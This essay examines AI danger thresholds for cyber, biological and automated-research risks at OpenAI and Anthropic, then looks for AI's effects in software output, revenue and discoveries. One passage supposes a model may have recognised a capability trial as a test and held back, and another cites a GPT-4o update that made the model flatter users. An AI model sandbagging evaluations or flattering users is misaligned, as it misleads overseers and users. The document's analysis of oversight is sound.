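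A regulator could have missed the first finished attack by watching only the ECI, or concluded that AI in general had leapt ahead by watching only the simulated attack. For a decision about cyber safeguards, the simulated attack is the better guide because it is closer to the harm. Anterola and colleagues call it the best public stand-in for the kind of ability the frameworks describe, but they caution that it doesn't directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed. They also base their proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk on it, because independent testers can verify whether a model finishes the attack.

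Mythos Preview did not cross an Anthropic cyber threshold, because Anthropic no longer had one, but the company still limited access to the model. A developer can therefore be careful without a formal threshold, though outsiders then have no published rule to hold it to.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber ability on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the model's system card, this was a precaution, as OpenAI had not shown that the model met the definition of High.

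On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full cyber abilities.

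The first Critical model came 208 days after the first High one. The record on the ECI had been rising by about 15 points a year, which would amount to eight or nine points in that time. OpenAI's obligations could therefore change a great deal between February and September without any jump in ability. This fits well with OpenAI's March 2025 statement, which described AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, but someone still has to decide which system is the first to need tighter control.

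The sequence also shows why it helps to act on a cautious "cannot rule out" judgment. OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it designated the model Critical. If it had waited until it was sure, people inside the company would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

The phrase can also hide how little a developer knows. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported the conclusion. Some of that evidence came only after the model's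 release, so it could not inform the release decision.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers help with producing known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons, which Anterola and colleagues associate with damage far beyond that of Covid-19.

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached the lower level, CB-1, as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. In Anthropic's trials, people who used the model scored 1.82 times as high as people who didn't. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against theft and misuse, even though it had not established that the model required them.

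The evidence of danger has not grown steadily with later models. Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 in these trials, just below a score of 2, the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and said that ruling out CB-2 was "less clear" for both. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, because none of the plans people made with the model's help was both much improved by that help and likely to succeed. But Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of the human participants on a biological design test, which Anthropic called an early sign of CB-2 ability that was not sufficient by itself.

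Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these small trials without confidence intervals, so both the near miss by Opus 4.5 and the drop after it may be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the trial as a test and held back. Anterola and colleagues don't offer a number for a biological threshold. Cyberattacks are common, so estimates of cyber risk can be checked against real cases, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of their likelihood are mostly expert opinion.

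Two levels still have a practical advantage. If Anthropic had only one category for dangerous biology, it would have applied it to Opus 4 in 2025, and its policy would have had no further category for later models.

### Has AI research passed Anthropic's line?

The research threshold has caused the most public disagreement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* why a company would want such a threshold. The more AI speeds up work on its successors, the less time people have to check each model before it helps build the next.

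*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

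If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of AI progress requires training methods to improve at more than twice their usual rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, training methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of improvement in one.

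Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this reasoning to individual researchers. She assumes that methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if computing power matters as much as labour, the pace rises only with the square root of the labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses the figure is now about ten. Her calculation would explain why Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive while the company moved only twice as fast. Her assumptions are loose, though, and she starts from the doubling, so the similarity between the two figures does not confirm it.

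Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR, where she works, had just estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. She had not worked on the assessment or seen its unredacted version.

Cotra's conclusion depends on the baseline. In her summary, the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and METR's estimate is very close to that threshold. Zinner adds that the policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. If the pace has doubled, METR's guess about AI's share of the increase implies that the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Cotra's reading is reasonable under the historical comparison, but under the second comparison the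 pace has not quite doubled.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 said this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

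The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met the threshold, but for different reasons. She thinks the measurements already show a doubling, whereas Anthropic said it did not rely on what it had observed from current models.

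Deciding by expectation is sensible here because a faster pace shows up in a benchmark trend only after the research that caused it. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. A week later, however, Zinner could find no announcement of the decision outside the filing.

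Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to record its critical AI development work, use AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, and improve its security and its tests for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the stricter recommendations for the whole industry.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic must also wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to work on its successors, except for safety research. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this kind of careful operation can make the risks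 small enough, and considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate".

### How large an update needs new tests

A full set of danger tests takes time, so a developer that releases models every few weeks needs a rule for when to repeat them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both quadruples it.

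At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute rises fourfold in seven to eight months. At double the pace, this takes less than four months, so the rule requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up. However, the increase must be measured from the last model tested. If new models come every seven weeks at ninefold yearly growth, each has only about 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. No single release would trigger an assessment if compared only with the previous one, although five in a row would multiply effective compute more than fourfold.

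Effective compute is a poor measure of improvements made after the main training, so the policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of them had built up. Even this rule would not have triggered an assessment of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users through a modest adjustment to its rewards.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The provider of a very powerful model is legally required to evaluate its risks, so the rule determines both who has to test and when. The threshold is easy to check if the figures are available, but somebody could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

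Anterola and colleagues ignore the inputs and measure the results. They start from OpenAI's research threshold, under which AI must produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Their version compares a company's new model with a predecessor at least three months older:

pace = (new model's ECI score − predecessor's score) ÷ years between them

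A model crosses the line if this pace is at least five times the company's earlier trend.

One test of the formula used Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The new pace was therefore about 2.7 times the earlier trend, well short of five times. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before it, raises the figure to 3.3.

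Marcus's "not far off trend" is hard to reconcile with 2.7 times the trend, but the two comparisons may use different trends. The scores of Anthropic's early models rose slowly, and by 2026 the whole industry was improving faster. Anthropic also uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI, so its scores can't be placed on the public scale.

The paper argues that OpenAI's threshold is equivalent to Anthropic's because each amounts to an extra year of progress. OpenAI's threshold is five times the old pace for "several months". Three months at that pace would bring 15 months of progress, a year more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, twice the old pace for a year, also adds a year. But the two are equivalent only if "several months" means three, since six months at five times the old pace would add two years. By the same count, Mythos Preview was about 0.6 years ahead of the old trend.

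The formula would also miss a company that moved at twice its old pace forever, which would gain an extra year of progress every year without ever crossing a fivefold line. On METR's figures, Anthropic's situation is much closer to this than to a short burst at five times the pace. Delaying a release could also keep a company under the line. A gain of 25 points in 100 days would be 5.6 times the earlier trend, but if the company held the model back for another 30 days, the result would fall to 4.3. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that outside auditors may need to see models before release.

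None of these rules would catch every change that matters. It would be better to combine them, running a quick screening test on every release and the full set of tests whenever the screening result, the effective compute or the time since the last assessment passes a limit. Adding a new tool to an old model should also count as a release, because Anterola and colleagues note that scores depend on the software around a model and on how much computation it is allowed to use.

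### Why draw a line at all?

There is plenty of evidence that these thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing special happens to a research team when its pace goes from 1.97 times the baseline to 2. METR derived the 1.97 figure from Anthropic's private August report, and Opus 4.5 happened to get the same score in the biological trials. In both cases, the measurement error was probably far larger than the 0.03 gap to the threshold. METR's estimate for October also varied widely with the choice of analysis, so whether a threshold has been reached can depend on the method.

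Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Opus 4 reached the third level in 2025, the policy included ability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive said it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

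Putting danger thresholds into law would stop companies from moving them. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. But Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objected that this would give officials great power without ensuring that they can be trusted, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

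The argument for setting a threshold even when danger rises gradually is that somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and the answer must be yes or no. Without a threshold, a developer can truthfully say that every release is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If each release adds 10% to some risk, ten releases multiply it by 2.6, though no single release gave the developer a particular reason to stop. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same way. Driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than at 49, but a limit of 50 lets police and drivers agree on what counts as speeding.

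A published threshold also gives outsiders something to check. If Anthropic had not named a threshold, METR could not have said that Anthropic's public report understated how close the company was to it. Anterola and colleagues want companies to share minimum thresholds because a developer with a vague threshold can claim to be as careful as its rivals while doing less, which puts pressure on the rivals to do less too.

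Because the exact threshold is arbitrary, there is reason to treat a near miss much like a crossing. A developer could add some safeguards at 1.5 times the baseline pace, more at 1.8 and the full set at 2, so that an error of a few hundredths would change little. It also makes sense to settle how the pace will be measured when setting the threshold. Anthropic's threshold of 2 was public long before November, but its baseline could be interpreted in more than one way, so Cotra and the company could reach the same answer for different reasons.

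## Looking for effects in work and the economy

Developers set danger thresholds in advance so that somebody can act in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effect on the economy will have no comparable threshold, however capable the models become. If they are right, a new model could cross a threshold in ability and still leave output, jobs and profits unchanged for years.

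### Why effects might come slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides the path from a new ability to its effects into four stages, using programming as the example. First, researchers invent a method, here the language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Next, early adopters make simple apps with it. People and organisations reorganise around it only in the last stage.

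Each stage has its own speed limit, which a better model may not raise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-20th century, although the downsides of not modernising are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made those parts fast.

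Kapoor and Narayanan contrast artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. By contrast, experts could disagree for years about whether general AI had arrived, and a company's announcement of it wouldn't give a hospital or a ministry anything to do differently. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) adds that governments can control nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known.

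This is a good argument against waiting for one great milestone, but a weaker one against narrower thresholds. OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber ability, for example, affected who could use the model and how. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that narrower thresholds exist, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such abilities necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient.

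They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models keep improving quickly, so they thought it strange that they gained new readers because people were disappointed with GPT-5.

### Faster routes to an effect

One reply is that AI spreads through software people already have. A company can give hundreds of millions of users a new model overnight, which was not possible with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor agree but argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using one on any given day.

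Later events partly support their critics. When GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning model automatically, use of it rose dramatically. This product change ended a delay that had lasted most of a year, and users didn't have to learn anything. Reorganising a company is harder, but some of what looks like slow human adaptation may just be the result of an awkward menu.

Another reply is that the first large effect may occur inside AI laboratories. *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. A laboratory can use its own model without finding customers or waiting for an industry to reorganise. If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR's estimate suggests, the effect might not appear in the wider economy until much later. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome external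 obstacles by improving its own design. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

They also concede that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Serious harm could therefore come well before measurable growth. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow in many fields but objects to the word "normal", because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That claim is about the eventual size of the effect, so it could be true even if the effect took decades.

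### A company that tried to double its output

Programming is the best place to look for early effects, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, and merging accepts it.

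The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This gave a lower factor of 1.46.

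Even that figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods gave average rises of only about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged people to experiment, so its gains are probably larger than most companies should expect.

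Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew gradually until it had roughly doubled after nine months of use. This is consistent with developers learning to use the tool, but the models were also improving during those months. The study tested for separate effects from the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As a check, it included a fake release in August 2025, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The study therefore can't show whether Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold that many programmers reported, even though the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after its release.

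### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Non-users from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because some were probably using AI privately.

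The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations, with activity before adoption set to 1.

| Measure | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage. Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

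Other counts show more activity than finished work. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that the 1,500 most downloaded packages for the programming language Python had a median of five or six releases each year from 2018 to 2025, although the data end too early to show much effect from the agents of late 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found about 1.1 million public files on GitHub named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. It cautions that rising activity doesn't establish how much usable software people have produced.

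Some of the loss occurs because code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing solutions that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

### How a bottleneck can hide a crossing

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, their model of a single stage can be simplified to:

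output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI-written work and H is the amount people can review and finish, both measured against a starting level of 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

| AI-written work | Human capacity | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

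Increasing AI-written work from twice to ten times its original level would barely change output. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. An economist who looked only at finished software could therefore miss a major advance in programming. If human capacity then doubled, output would roughly double, perhaps years after the models had learned to write the code.

The bottleneck could ease if a model became good enough to review code, a company decided that some changes no longer need a human reviewer, or a regulator or insurer accepted automated checks. The final step could be small, but if many companies took it at about the same time, the effect on output would look sudden. People would then probably credit the latest model for an ability that several earlier models already had.

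The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to change its review process. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew so much, the number with such comments still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in reviewers, but most of the extra work passed review with less human attention.

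The company didn't reverse code changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this measure would miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. If such problems appear later, the work of fixing them will offset part of the gain in output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests at 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for both AI-written and other changes. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with agents. Lack of trust can also limit the use of AI. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that Claude Mythos Preview's record on METR's tasks won't by itself persuade companies to hand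 over control.

### What firms use and what they pay

Surveys of firms show gradual change. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. The consultancy McKinsey found more large firms scaling up their use of agents, but no increase in the share reporting an effect on profits. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

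A yes-or-no question about AI use can miss a large change within a firm, because a company that goes from a few chatbot subscriptions to hundreds of agents answers "yes" both times. Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of how much more its customers are using AI. The company has now confirmed its figures in an S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public.

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports Anthropic's filed revenue as $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) give revenue for the second and third quarters of both years. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

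| Quarter | Revenue, billions of dollars | Multiple of previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | – |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 2.1 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 1.8 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 2.3 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 2.4 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 1.5 |

Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing in 2025, sped up sharply for two quarters and then fell back to its earlier rate. If revenue had kept growing 1.5-fold each quarter after December 2025, it would have reached about $7 billion by the third quarter of 2026 rather than $17 billion, which put Anthropic a little over two quarters ahead of the old trend. The surge is some of the best economic evidence for a threshold crossing because it began just after the release that many programmers remember as a turning point.

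This evidence is still indirect. Anthropic also launched new products and may have taken customers from rivals. The Tribune reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But customers' spending measures what AI costs them, and the benefit may be much smaller. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

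Anthropic's own results became less encouraging in the latest quarter, when the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Some widely quoted figures also remain unconfirmed. The company's first IPO filing left blank its valuation and its run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). The valuation estimates of around $2 trillion come from the press.

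### Have discoveries sped up?

New discoveries are closer to a useful result than lines of code are. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to look for changes in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data. The researchers audited the results but expect that mistakes remain.

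Cyber security showed the sharpest change. The table compares the flaws four software makers disclosed in 2025 with those they disclosed in part of 2026. cURL transfers data between computers, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly pace relative to 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
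| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft leave most of their increase unexplained. Finders may not have mentioned their use of AI, or companies may have spent more on conventional searches because they feared AI attacks. The acceleration was generally smaller for more serious flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Attacks can come months or years after disclosure, so this gap may close.

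In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. Monthly papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July on the main preprint server. Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, so METR also checked older lists of open problems. Problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 were solved at a rate of just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first seven or eight months after he revised it in December 2025, people and AI systems resolved two more problems and half of another. At the old rate, the chance of at least three such results in that time would be a little over one in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

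Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven records, which covered tasks such as compressing text and training small neural networks. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware. AI helped set some records. For example, a system from the company Hiverge cut the time needed to train an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier improvements had been as large. Some of the seven records change too rarely to show an acceleration within a few months.

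METR found the result for algorithms puzzling, because AI companies had announced several efficiency gains from their own models. One explanation is that companies have good reason not to publish faster ways to train models. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes this more plausible. Models may also be better at finding flaws than at improving algorithms, or people may have paid for more searches for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws.

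### Patterns that would favour each view

The update view predicts that output will rise as people learn to use the tools, with different firms benefiting at different times and no lasting break in the trend after a major release. The gradual gains in He and colleagues' study fit this well. A Census figure that kept rising by a few points a year would also fit, as would a release count that slowly caught up with the amount of code.

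If the threshold view is right, several independent measures of the same kind of work should change abruptly soon after a capable model becomes available, and measures of work the model can't do should show no similar change. The cyber security records come closest to this pattern. To tell whether better models or bigger budgets explain it, researchers would need to know the cost of finding each flaw. If the cost fell steadily until large searches became worth paying for, the models crossed a practical threshold without a jump in ability. If it fell sharply with one model, a jump in ability would be more likely.

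If review is a bottleneck, AI-written work would grow much faster than finished work for a long time, and finished work would then rise rapidly when the review process changed. The date of that rise would be weak evidence of when the models gained the ability. Researchers would need to test older models under the new process. If the older models did nearly as well as newer ones, the change in review caused most of the rise.

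An employer can run a cleaner test than most of these studies by randomly assigning half its teams to a new model and half to the old one for two months, with the same review rules for both. Counting finished projects and later repairs would show whether the new model improved the work. A second trial could keep the model the same and change only the review rules, which would show how much of the model's ability the company had left unused.
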